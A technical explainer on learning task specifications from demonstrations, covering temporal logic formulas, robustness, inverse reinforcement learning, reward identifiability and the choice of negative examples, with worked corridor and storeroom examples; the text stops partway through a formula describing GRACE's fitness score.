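# How a specification learned from demonstrations can differ from the intended objective

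## Learning a task specification from demonstrations

Methods for learning specifications from demonstrations, used in robotics and machine learning, infer what a task requires from recordings of someone doing it well. They produce an explicit test or score for behaviour, such as a logical formula or a short program. Engineers can read it, use it to check a working machine, or train a new machine against it. These methods exist because people often find it easier to show a task than to write down what it requires. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a service robot's user who knows how the robot should pick up and deliver objects but cannot express this as a formula.

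Suppose a worker steers a robot by remote control to fetch a parcel in a storeroom. The parcel sits on a shelf at the far end, the desk is by the door, and a patch of wet floor lies on the straight line between them. The worker records ten runs, steering around the patch each time. Someone who wants the robot to do the job alone then has a computer search the recordings for what they have in common. In all ten, the robot reaches the desk with the parcel and stays off the wet floor. It may also keep to the left-hand wall, never reverse, and arrive within forty seconds every time. The worker cared only about the first two facts, but nothing in the recordings distinguishes them from the others. The worker may also have wishes that never came up in the recordings, such as wanting the robot to stop for a person who steps into the aisle.

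### The basic terms

The storeroom and the robot's body make up the *environment*, which has a set of states (where the robot is, whether it holds the parcel), a set of actions (move, turn, grip), and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, label each state with the basic yes-or-no statements, called *predicates*, that are true in it. Three predicates are enough for the storeroom: *parcel* (the robot is holding the parcel), *desk* (it is at the desk) and *wet* (it is on the wet floor).

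A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, and sometimes actions, recorded from the start to the finish of one run. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from what the robot has observed. A *demonstration*, or expert trajectory, is a trajectory produced by someone or something performing the task as wanted, here the worker with the remote control. The *training environment* is the storeroom as it was on the day of the recordings. The *learner* is the system whose policy will later have to satisfy the specification the computer infers.

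The *intended objective* is what the worker wants, including any unstated conditions. A *specification* is an explicit test or score for trajectories, meant to represent that objective. A pass-or-fail specification is equivalent to the set of trajectories that pass. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification this way, as the subset of all possible trajectories of a given length that counts as doing the task.

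### Temporal logic and robustness

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing such sets. It joins predicates with "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬), and adds operators that range over the steps of a trajectory.

F means "eventually", so F *desk* holds if the robot is at the desk at one or more steps. G means "always", so G ¬*wet* holds if the robot is off the wet floor at every step. U means "until", so ¬*desk* U *parcel* holds if the robot picks up the parcel at some step and stays away from the desk at every step before that. Under the usual definition of "until", a run in which the robot never picks up the parcel fails the formula, even if the robot never goes to the desk.

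The two things the worker cared about are written as F(*parcel* ∧ *desk*) ∧ G ¬*wet*. Operators can also be nested, as in the formula that Roy and Huang's user could not write, G(*pickup* → X(¬*pickup* U *deliver*)). The arrow means "if … then" and X means "at the next step", so the formula requires a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between.

Changing the order of symbols in a temporal logic formula can greatly change its meaning. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep off an epoxy floor, but the printed formula contains ¬G *epoxy*, which only rules out spending the entire run on the epoxy. The correct formula is G ¬*epoxy*, which means that the robot is never on the epoxy. The slip is harmless in a review article, but a robot built to satisfy the printed formula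 could cross the epoxy repeatedly.

These formulas give a yes or a no. Signal temporal logic, a related language for measured quantities, also gives a number. Each of its predicates compares a measurement with a threshold, and the margin is the score. If the robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from the wet patch and is 0.5 metres away, the predicate scores 0.3. The score of a whole formula is its *robustness*, a measure of how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates it. "Always" takes the lowest score over the run and "eventually" the highest:

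robustness of G φ = min over time of the score of φ
robustness of F φ = max over time of the score of φ

The robustness of two formulas joined by "and" is the lower of their two values, and "not" reverses the sign. If the robot's distance from the patch at five moments is 1.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 metres, the formula "always at least 0.2 metres from the patch" has robustness 0.1. If the robot's closest approach to the desk is 0.2 metres, at the end of the run, "eventually within 0.5 metres of the desk" has robustness 0.3. The two formulas joined by "and" have robustness 0.1, so the single closest pass to the patch determines the score of the whole run.

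Robustness is awkward to use with methods that learn by small adjustments, because it is built from minimums and maximums, so only one moment of the run affects the result. Some researchers replace these with smoothed averages, but that can reverse the verdict. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, take a signal with the values 2, 1.1, 1, 0 and −1, counted from step 0, and the formula "at some step from 1 to 4 the value exceeds 1". The true robustness is 0.1, a pass, but a common smoothing gives about −0.2, a fail. They propose a different smoothing that keeps the sign. Robustness is also less useful for predicates that have no margin to measure. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) contrasts the distance to a goal, which shrinks as the robot approaches, with a light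 that is either on or off and can score only +1 or −1. Robustness likewise adds nothing to a plain yes or no for a floor sensor that reports only "wet" or "dry".

### Rewards, programs and discriminators

A specification can be a *reward function* instead of a formula, giving a number to each state, or to each state and action. The score of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. Usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic policy-gradient method, in which each update makes the actions of high-scoring trajectories more probable and those of low-scoring ones less so.

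*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. One common version treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, perhaps +10 for being at the desk with the parcel and −5 for each step on the wet floor. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the task as finding weights for which an optimised policy has the same average feature totals as the expert. Many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all policies equally good, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this observation to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the field's founding papers, and count the ambiguity among the field's main challenges.

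A reward function can be a program instead of a table of weights. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write Python functions that take a state and return a numerical reward. A programmer can read and correct these functions.

The *discriminator* is at the opposite end. It is a trained classifier that scores how likely a trajectory or state is to come from the expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) train a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and use its output as the training signal for the learner's policy. The objective exists only in the weights of a neural network and changes as the learner improves.

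### From recordings to a specification

Whatever form the specification takes, the work falls into five steps.

1. Collect demonstrations. This settles the training environment as well as the behaviour.
2. Choose *negative examples*, the trajectories that the fitting procedure has to reject. They may come from random actions, from degraded copies of the demonstrations, or from the learner's own attempts. With none at all, a formula that is true of every trajectory would fit, which is why Kasenberg and Scheutz look for formulas that random behaviour violates.
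3. Choose a language: the predicates, operators and permitted length of a formula, or the features of a reward. Without the predicate *wet*, or something that coincides with it, no formula can express avoiding the wet floor.
4. Fit. The procedure searches the language for a *separating formula*, one that every demonstration satisfies and every negative example violates. Since people sometimes label recordings wrongly, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, start from a looser version of the problem: find the smallest formula that misclassifies less than a chosen fraction of the trajectories.
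5. Refine. In a *refinement loop*, the learner trains a policy on the current specification, its trajectories join the negative examples, and the fitting starts again.

GRACE goes through all five. It takes its demonstrations from people or an expert policy, gets its first negative examples from random actions, and writes its programs in Python. During fitting, the language model repeatedly rewrites the better programs, and its prompt includes examples of states that those programs score badly. A policy trained on the best program then supplies more negative examples. In one test on BabyAI, a set of simulated maze tasks, Sapora and colleagues ran the fitting step on only eight expert and eight negative trajectories per task.

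### Three senses of divergence

A learned specification can differ from the intended objective in its wording, in the trajectories it accepts, or in how a policy trained on it behaves. It can differ in one of these ways without differing in another.

In the mildest case, the learned formula differs from the intended one only in wording. For example, ¬F *wet*, "not eventually on the wet floor", is the same test as G ¬*wet*. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent when they accept exactly the same trajectories. They also define a looser relation, equivalence relative to an environment, which ignores trajectories that cannot occur there. Suppose the robot starts from a charging point, and the only way from there to the desk leads past the shelf. Then "eventually at the desk" and "eventually at the shelf, and at the desk after that" accept the same trajectories, and no recording from that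 storeroom can distinguish them. If a second door is added that lets the robot reach the desk without passing the shelf, the two formulas are no longer equivalent there.

A single trajectory can show that a learned specification differs from the intended objective. A trajectory that one accepts and the other rejects is called a *counterexample*, and it can be very short. Roy and Huang compare *a* U *b* with F *b*. A two-step trajectory with neither *a* nor *b* true at the first step and *b* true at the second satisfies F *b* but violates *a* U *b*. A disagreement is more serious when counterexamples occur more often. Roy and Huang measure error as the probability that the two formulas disagree on a trajectory drawn from a stated distribution, so the same pair of formulas can have almost no error on random trajectories and a large error on another collection.

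A specification can match the intended objective on nearly every run tested and still train the wrong behaviour. If the storeroom formula leaves out the wet floor, only F(*parcel* ∧ *desk*) remains. This formula agrees with the worker's wishes on all ten demonstrations. It also agrees with them on nearly all random runs, because a robot that moves at random hardly ever delivers anything, and a run without a delivery fails by either standard. But a policy trained to satisfy the formula as quickly as possible will drive straight through the wet patch, because training favours the rare trajectories that the formula accepts and the worker would reject.

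A wrong specification can also produce the right behaviour. Arriving within forty seconds is a *spurious feature* if it distinguishes the demonstrations from the negative examples but is not part of what the worker wanted. A formula that includes it rejects slow but good deliveries. A policy trained on that formula may still do everything the worker wanted, as long as the way around the patch takes less than forty seconds. Similarly, Arora and Doshi point out that rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that differ only for a few states and actions can produce very different policies. The numerical difference between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to how differently the resulting policies behave.

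Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues studied an agent that has to reach a recharging tile on a small grid without touching lava. They used a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from demonstrations. On the original grid, the best path under that reward avoids the lava and reaches a charger. When they removed one recharging tile and changed nothing else, the best path under the same reward ran through the lava. Their discount factor was 0.69, so a reward five steps away keeps only about 16 per cent of its value, and a short path with a finite penalty can score higher than a long, safe detour. The example is a single toy grid, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

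A formula containing "always off the lava" does not allow any such trade-off between safety and speed. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* that learned policies and rewards are tied to the environment of the demonstrations, and that a formal specification transfers better to a new one. Arora and Doshi argue that rewards at least transfer better than policies. Some caution about formulas also seems warranted, because the recordings from the storeroom with the second door were not enough to determine which formula to carry over.

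### Explaining, monitoring and training

If a formula is meant to explain what the worker was doing, its wording matters. Fahim and colleagues prefer a short formula with a few errors to a longer one with none, because the longer one is harder to understand and so less useful. It also matters which trajectories the formula accepts, because an explanation that gets some runs wrong is partly false. How a policy trained on the formula would behave does not matter for this purpose.

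A monitor checks runs as they happen and raises an alarm when one fails. Equivalent formulas raise the same alarms, so what matters is which trajectories a formula accepts, particularly among those the monitored machine can produce, and not how it is worded. A monitor that lacks the clause about the wet floor will give correct verdicts while the robot keeps to the dry route, but will raise no alarm the first time the robot leaves it.

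In training, the resulting behaviour is what counts, and here some ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards often fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited, and they state when this does no damage. Let R* be the true reward, f(R) the data that a reward R would give rise to, and g(R) the thing one wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data are good enough if, for every R,

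f(R) = f(R*) implies g(R) = g(R*).

Any reward that fits the demonstrations may be good enough in one environment but not in another, because an optimal policy is optimal only for a particular environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in the setting theorists usually study, demonstrations from one environment leave an ambiguity in the reward that is specific to that environment. Demonstrations in as few as two environments can remove this ambiguity if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Ten recordings from one storeroom may therefore be enough to train a robot for that storeroom but not for the one next door.

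## Fitting a formula to expert and random trajectories, and what a perfect fit shows

Without negative examples, a formula that no behaviour could violate fits the demonstrations perfectly. In temporal logic, the simplest such formula is G ⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. Negative examples are usually easiest to get from random behaviour, since a computer can generate it without any information about the task.

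### Specifications that fit anything

Rewards have the same problem, as the all-zero reward showed. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called it degeneracy, and worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list R with one number per state. Let P_E be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts, and P_a the same table when some other action *a* replaces the expert's. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every such *a* and in every state,

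(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_E)⁻¹R is the discounted reward that the expert collects from each state onward. The inequality means that the expert's action leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies the inequality by reducing it to 0 ≥ 0.

Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one excludes a zero reward, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero still fit, as Skanda Vaidyanath points out in a review of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell instead looked for the reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, and subtracted a penalty for large rewards. If the penalty is too heavy, the best solution is again a zero reward. When the computer has only recorded trajectories, it compares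 whole policies. It first compares the expert's policy with a random one, and each later comparison uses a policy trained on the current reward, as Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

Preferring a reward with a wide margin is sensible, but that preference comes from the researcher, because the demonstrations are equally compatible with the rewards it discards.

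### Violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz applied the comparison with random behaviour to temporal logic. They began by rejecting a plain pass-or-fail score. Under the formula G *p*, such a score treats a trajectory in which *p* fails once exactly like one in which *p* never holds. They replaced it with a *violation cost*, based on the fewest time steps that one would have to delete from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula:

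Viol(φ, τ) = min over sets N of Σ γ^*t* for *t* in N, where τ without the steps in N satisfies φ.

Suppose the storeroom robot crosses the wet floor at steps 3 and 4, and γ is 0.9. Deleting those two steps makes G ¬*wet* true, with a penalty of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or about 1.39. A trajectory that already satisfies the formula has a penalty of zero. If deleting steps cannot help, for instance because the formula is "eventually at the desk" and the robot can no longer get there, the penalty is the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), which is the same as for deleting every step forever.

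Random behaviour needs a cost as well. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not sample random runs. They assumed that the environment's transition probabilities are known and calculated the expected cost of a policy π that picks every available action with equal probability. The calculation runs a small state machine alongside the environment. Its state *q* records how far the trajectory has progressed with the formula, and *q*′ is what *q* becomes after the machine reads the new state *s*′. The program then repeats the following update until the numbers settle:

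Viol(*s*, *q*) ← Σ_a π(*a*) Σ_s′ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · min{1 + γ Viol(*s*′, *q*), γ Viol(*s*′, *q*′)}.

The first option inside the braces skips the new state and pays 1. The second reads it and pays nothing immediately.

A formula's score is the violation cost of the demonstrations minus that of random behaviour, so a strongly negative score is good. G ⊤ scores exactly zero because both costs are zero. The state-based version of the score adds up the violation costs of the recorded state sequences and subtracts the random policy's cost once for each recording. The action-based version subtracts the random policy's expected cost from that of a policy built from the demonstrator's chosen actions. This policy chooses at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation, or among all available actions if the situation never came up.

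The formulas describe endless trajectories but the recordings are finite, so in the state-based version Kasenberg and Scheutz assumed that the demonstrator acts at random once the recording stops. They conceded that this is probably wrong, but assuming continued good behaviour would have artificially lowered the cost of every candidate formula.

The second objective is complexity, which they measured as the number of symbols in the formula. They kept every formula that no other formula in the same run beat on both fit and length, without setting a fixed trade-off between the two. They searched using genetic programming, which treats formulas as trees, swaps branches between good ones and makes random changes. Each run had 100 formulas and lasted 50 generations, and they made 20 runs for each version of the score. They searched only formulas that begin with G.

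### What the search found

The first test domain, SlimChance, has two states, good and bad, and two actions. *Try* leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and *notry* never does. The intended objective is G *good*. In three ten-step recordings, the demonstrator chose *try* at every step and reached the good state once.

The second, CleaningWorld, has 77 states that track the dirt in a room and the battery of a vacuum-cleaning robot. The intended objective is G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Nothing in this domain is random, so the three recordings are identical. The room starts with five units of dirt. The robot vacuums twice, recharges, vacuums twice more and recharges again, and one unit of dirt remains when the recording stops.

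The table gives the main results. The symbol ⊥ means a statement that is always false, and ∨ means "or". The last column counts the runs in which no other formula beat the listed one on both fit and length.

| Domain and score | Formula | Score | Symbols | Runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimChance, states | G ⊥ | −0.314 | 2 | 18 |
| SlimChance, states | G *good* (intended) | −0.314 | 2 | 2 |
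| SlimChance, actions | G *good* (intended) | −0.462 | 2 | 20 |
| SlimChance, actions | G(*good* ∨ X *good*) | −0.940 | 5 | 5 |
| CleaningWorld, states | G *roomClean* | −208.70 | 2 | 20 |
| CleaningWorld, states | G(F *roomClean*) | −216.91 | 3 | 20 |
| CleaningWorld, states | G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*) (intended) | −215.79 | 5 | 0 |
| CleaningWorld, actions | G(F *roomClean*) | −75.157 | 3 | 20 |
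| CleaningWorld, actions | G(F(*roomClean* ∨ *dock*)) | −75.158 | 5 | 3 |
| CleaningWorld, actions | G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*) (intended) | −75.106 | 5 | 0 |

In SlimChance, the state-based score usually led to G ⊥, a formula that no trajectory can satisfy. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this result obviously incorrect and attribute it to the score leaving out actions. A demonstrator who constantly tries for a rare event still seldom achieves it, so the recorded states look much like failure. The action-based score recovered the intended formula in all 20 runs.

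Even then, G(*good* ∨ X *good*), which requires only that each step or the one after it be good, scored about twice as well on fit as the intended formula. A plausible reason is that each rare success satisfies this formula at two consecutive steps, so it avoids two deletions instead of one. The intended formula stayed on the list because it is shorter, but a designer who cared only about fit would have chosen the wrong formula.

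In CleaningWorld the search generated the intended formula, but G(F *roomClean*), "the room is clean again and again", fit better and was shorter. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the winning formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they are simpler and generate identical trajectories. That is a fair defence if the aim is to explain this robot in this room, but it does not show that the method could recover a condition about *how* the room should become clean.

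The search returned G *roomClean* in every run, even though the room is never clean in the recordings and the formula fails at every recorded step. Presumably it scores well because the robot ends the recordings charged and nearly finished, while a robot acting at random from the start often drains its battery before finishing. A robot that returns to its charger forever and never cleans anything would satisfy another formula on the list, G(F(*roomClean* ∨ *dock*)). The search also returned G(F(*undock* U *roomClean*)), which is equivalent to G(F *roomClean*), so the 0.0003 difference between their scores can only be numerical error.

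Both domains are very small, and the action-based runs on the larger one took about nine hours each. Kasenberg and Scheutz also note that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would probably have recovered both objectives faster. Still, the experiments separate two easily confused questions: how well a formula distinguishes the demonstrator from random behaviour, and whether the demonstrator had that formula in mind.

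### A corridor with five cells

We can work out every probability by hand in a smaller example. A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and takes four steps, each left or right. A step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. The expert always goes right, and the intended objective is "reach cell 4". A random robot tosses a fair coin at each step, so there are 16 equally likely random runs. The fitting procedure receives the expert's run and ten random runs, and searches for a formula that separates the expert's run from the random ones.

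| Formula | Random runs that satisfy it, out of 16 | Chance that ten random runs all violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 1 | 15 | practically zero |
| Reach cell 2 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Reach cell 3 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Reach cell 4 (intended) | 1 | 52% |
| Never move left | 1 | 52% |

Three of the 16 possible random runs satisfy "reach cell 3": the one that goes right four times, the one that turns back only at the last step, and the one that wastes its first step against the wall. Each random run therefore violates the formula with probability 13/16. The probability that all ten violate it, so that this wrong formula separates the expert and random runs perfectly, is (13/16)^10, or about 12.5 per cent.

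Ten violations in ten random runs are weak evidence. If random runs satisfied a formula 26 per cent of the time, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that all ten violated it. The evidence is weaker still when a computer has searched many formulas. Out of a thousand candidates that fit the expert and hold for 3 in 16 random runs, about 125 on average would be violated in all ten runs.

The formula "never move left" poses a different problem. In this corridor, it and "reach cell 4" accept the same single run, which goes right four times. The two formulas therefore agree on every recording made here, whether by an expert, a random robot or a robot trying to cheat. But they specify different objectives, because in a corridor with the goal on the robot's left, a robot that never moves left would never reach it.

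### Labels record who produced a run

Even the intended objective separates the expert from all ten random runs only about 52 per cent of the time, since (15/16)^10 is about 0.52. In the other 48 per cent, at least one random run goes right four times and reaches cell 4. The procedure labels any such run as random and looks for a formula that rejects it, although the run did what the worker wanted. The run is also identical to the demonstration, so no formula can accept one and reject the other.

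The labels in such a data set record who produced each trajectory, and nobody has checked whether it succeeded. In most tasks, label and success nearly coincide, because random behaviour hardly ever succeeds. Where they differ, extra data makes things worse. With 23 random runs instead of ten, the chance that "reach cell 3" survives falls below 1 per cent, but the chance that the intended objective survives also falls, to 23 per cent.

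If the lucky run differs from the demonstration, the procedure can still find a formula that fits perfectly, but it may be a worse formula. If the robot has five steps instead of four, and the expert spends the last one pushing against the far wall, three of the 32 possible random runs reach cell 4 and only one never moves left. "Reach cell 4" perfectly separates the demonstration from ten random runs about 37 per cent of the time, and "never move left" does so about 73 per cent of the time, so the wrong formula is roughly twice as likely as the right one to fit perfectly.

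This bias is fairly general. If the demonstrations satisfy the intended objective, a formula that accepts only the demonstrated trajectories will reject every random run that the intended objective rejects, and perhaps more. A procedure that counts rejections will therefore never rank the true goal above this narrower description. Comparing averages helps with the contradictory labels but does not remove the bias, since 1 in 32 is less than 3 in 32. Varied demonstrations counteract the bias by making a narrow description harder to write, and a preference for short formulas does so by penalizing such a description.

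Fahim and colleagues' method tolerates some misclassified trajectories, so it would keep "reach cell 4" as a candidate even if a random run reaches the cell by luck. A more direct remedy is for someone to watch the random runs and mark the successes. But that takes human effort, and a person who can reliably mark successes is already supplying part of the specification.

### Which errors more data can remove

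How to correct a wrong formula depends on what kind of trajectory would expose it.

More random data is enough to rule out a wrong formula when random behaviour produces counterexamples to it fairly often. "Reach cell 3" is one such formula, since two of the 16 random runs reach cell 3 without reaching cell 4, and either would eliminate it. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this kind of sampling error by calculating the random policy's cost from known probabilities.

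Other errors can be corrected only with purposeful runs. If the corridor is extended to cells 0 to 20 and 20 steps are allowed, "reach cell 19" holds for only three random runs in 1,048,576, so a thousand random runs would expose the error only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A robot trained to satisfy "reach cell 19" gets there every time but doesn't need to take the last step to the right, so its first few attempts would probably include a counterexample. The missing clause about the wet floor in the storeroom is another such error. Adding G ¬*wet* would reject hardly any more random runs, so a procedure that prefers short formulas will leave it out. Purposeful runs can come from the learner or from other sources, such as people's failed attempts.

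No behaviour in the training environment can help with the remaining errors. For example, "never move left" and "reach cell 4" cannot be told apart in four steps from cell 0. The starting point and the length of a run limit the possible trajectories, as the walls do. A fifth step would be enough to distinguish the two formulas, because a robot could then turn back after reaching cell 4. The CleaningWorld formulas that Kasenberg and Scheutz defended have much the same problem, since they lead to the same trajectories in that room as the intended objective.

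A perfect fit looks the same in all three cases, so the fit alone does not indicate what to collect next.

### What a fully known expert leaves undetermined

For rewards, theorists have worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains when data are unlimited. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the expert's exact probability of taking each action in each state is known, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

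An expert who always takes the best action reveals little about the reward, because a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else would explain any such expert's behaviour. Cao and colleagues therefore study an expert who maximises reward plus λ times a bonus for keeping choices varied. This expert takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often, so the probabilities give information about how much better some actions are than others.

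Even this is not enough. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the expert takes action *a* in state *s*, and T(*s*′|*s*,*a*) the probability that this leads to *s*′. Pick any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

f(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ_s′ T(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *v*(*s*′)

produces exactly the observed policy, and *v*(*s*) turns out to be the value of being in state *s* under that reward. All rewards that fit have this form. With *n* states and *k* actions a reward consists of *nk* numbers. The policy fixes *n*(*k* − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and *n* remain free.

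The five-cell corridor has ten reward numbers, of which the policy fixes five. Suppose that runs now go on for ever, that a step to the right in cell 4 leaves the robot there, and that the expert goes right 90 per cent of the time in every cell. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, three choices of *v* give these rewards:

| Move | *v* = 0 everywhere | *v* = −10 in cell 4, 0 elsewhere | *v* = +10 in cell 4, 0 elsewhere |
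|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from cells 0 to 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Right, from cell 3 into cell 4 | −0.1 | +8.9 | −9.1 |
| Right, staying in cell 4 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Left, from cells 0 to 3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Left, from cell 4 | −2.3 | −12.3 | +7.7 |

The first reward, a version of "never move left", discourages moving left and does not depend on which cell the robot is in. The second, a version of "reach cell 4", gives a large positive reward on arrival in that cell. The third gives a large negative reward on arrival in cell 4, so that arriving seems to be a punishment, and then returns the same amount later. All three produce exactly the same expert, with identical probabilities.

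*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, so no better estimator could remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier result to more general state spaces and adds that rewards for behaviour that never occurs are also undetermined. This matters because real demonstrators avoid many states entirely. Some researchers add an assumption to choose among the rewards that fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries or a simple matrix structure. If the assumption is wrong, the chosen reward may be wrong too. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit,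 and study what happens when someone uses one of them in a new environment.

### When a second environment settles the reward

The ambiguity arises because the expert's choices depend on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Observing a second expert who has the same reward function but weighs the future differently can separate the two. For example, an expert in the same corridor with a discount factor of zero considers only the next reward. This expert's choices in cell 3 are enough to tell the three reward functions in the table apart. The expert still goes right 90 per cent of the time under the first, but over 99.99 per cent under the second and about 0.1 per cent under the third.

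Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Let the two settings have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities T and T̃, and consider functions *w* and *w̃* on the states for which

*w*(*s*) − γ Σ_s′ T(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *w*(*s*′) = *w̃*(*s*) − γ̃ Σ_s′ T̃(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *w̃*(*s*′) for every *s* and *a*.

Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that would go unnoticed in one of the two settings, so when the sides are equal, the change would go unnoticed in both. If the equation holds only when *w* or *w̃* is constant, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. The condition fails if the two settings are identical. For two environments with the same discount factor, the condition is a precise form of the earlier requirement that actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

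The layout of the environments can matter more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Teaching in one grid recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that a learned reward will transfer, even when it is not fully determined, if the transition matrices of the different environments are linearly independent. This does not settle how to choose suitable environments in practice.

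Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations come close to having a second solution, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The theorem also requires both experts to have the same reward, so it does not cover a worker who cares about speed in one storeroom and about noise in the next. The equations may then have no solution, which would at least alert the researcher that no single reward of the assumed kind explains both sets of recordings.

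## Choosing the trajectories to compare against

The choice of negative examples determines what the fit learns from the demonstrations. Comparing the worker's ten storeroom recordings with random motion mainly shows what purposeful driving looks like. The recordings show that the wet floor matters when they are compared with runs that carried the parcel straight across it.

| Negative examples | A wrong specification they can expose | What they tend to miss | Cost |
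|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | "Stay off the wet floor", with no delivery | Conditions that matter only to a robot able to deliver | Almost none in simulation |
| Demonstrations with added noise | "Get close to the desk" | Failures that small slips don't produce, such as a different route | Low, but some noisy runs succeed |
| Deliberate near misses | "Deliver the parcel by any route" | Mistakes that nobody thought of | A person who knows the rule, and sometimes a real accident |
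| Recordings of other tasks | "Drive without bumping into anything" | Whether the robot finished this task, and how well | Low if the recordings exist |
| The learner's own runs | Shortcuts that the current specification allows | Conditions that the learner never happens to break | A training run for each batch |
| None | Nothing directly | Depends on the assumption that replaces them | A strong assumption about the task or the demonstrator |

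Negative examples rule out only the specifications that accept them, so they can expose a specification that is too broad but not one that is too narrow, such as "deliver by the dry route within forty seconds". Only a good delivery that takes longer than forty seconds would expose that error, and someone has to label it as good.

### Noise and near misses

In the five-cell corridor, there was about a 12.5 per cent chance that ten purely random runs would all violate the wrong formula "reach cell 3" and so fail to rule it out. Suppose the negatives are instead copies of the expert's run in which each move has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by a coin toss. The robot then goes right with probability 0.75 at each step. About 21 per cent of the copies reach cell 3 but not cell 4, and the chance that ten copies all violate "reach cell 3" falls to about 0.06 per cent. But 32 per cent of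 the copies still reach cell 4, and even more would with less noise. As a result, the intended formula separates the expert from all ten copies only about 2 per cent of the time.

Adding noise therefore produces useful failures, but also some successes that are wrongly labelled as failures. It works best when a small error nearly always makes the task fail, or when the fitting procedure can tolerate some wrong labels. Learning from rankings requires only the weaker assumption that noisier runs are worse on average.

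A deliberate near miss avoids the labelling problem. One run that goes right three times and then turns back rules out "reach cell 3" for certain and leaves "reach cell 4" possible. But someone has to think of the mistake and stage it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson point out in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that it can be unsafe to ask a demonstrator to drop a fragile object or crash into an obstacle. A simulator removes the danger, but someone still has to think of the mistake.

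### How GRACE scores a reward program

GRACE, the system in which a language model writes reward functions in Python, is a useful case because Sapora and colleagues took negatives from a different source in each of three domains. The same fitness function ranks the candidate programs in all of them:

fitness(r) = average of log D(*s*) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(*s*)) over negative states,

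D(*s*) = exp(r(*s*)) / (exp(r(*s*)) + π(*a*|*s*)).

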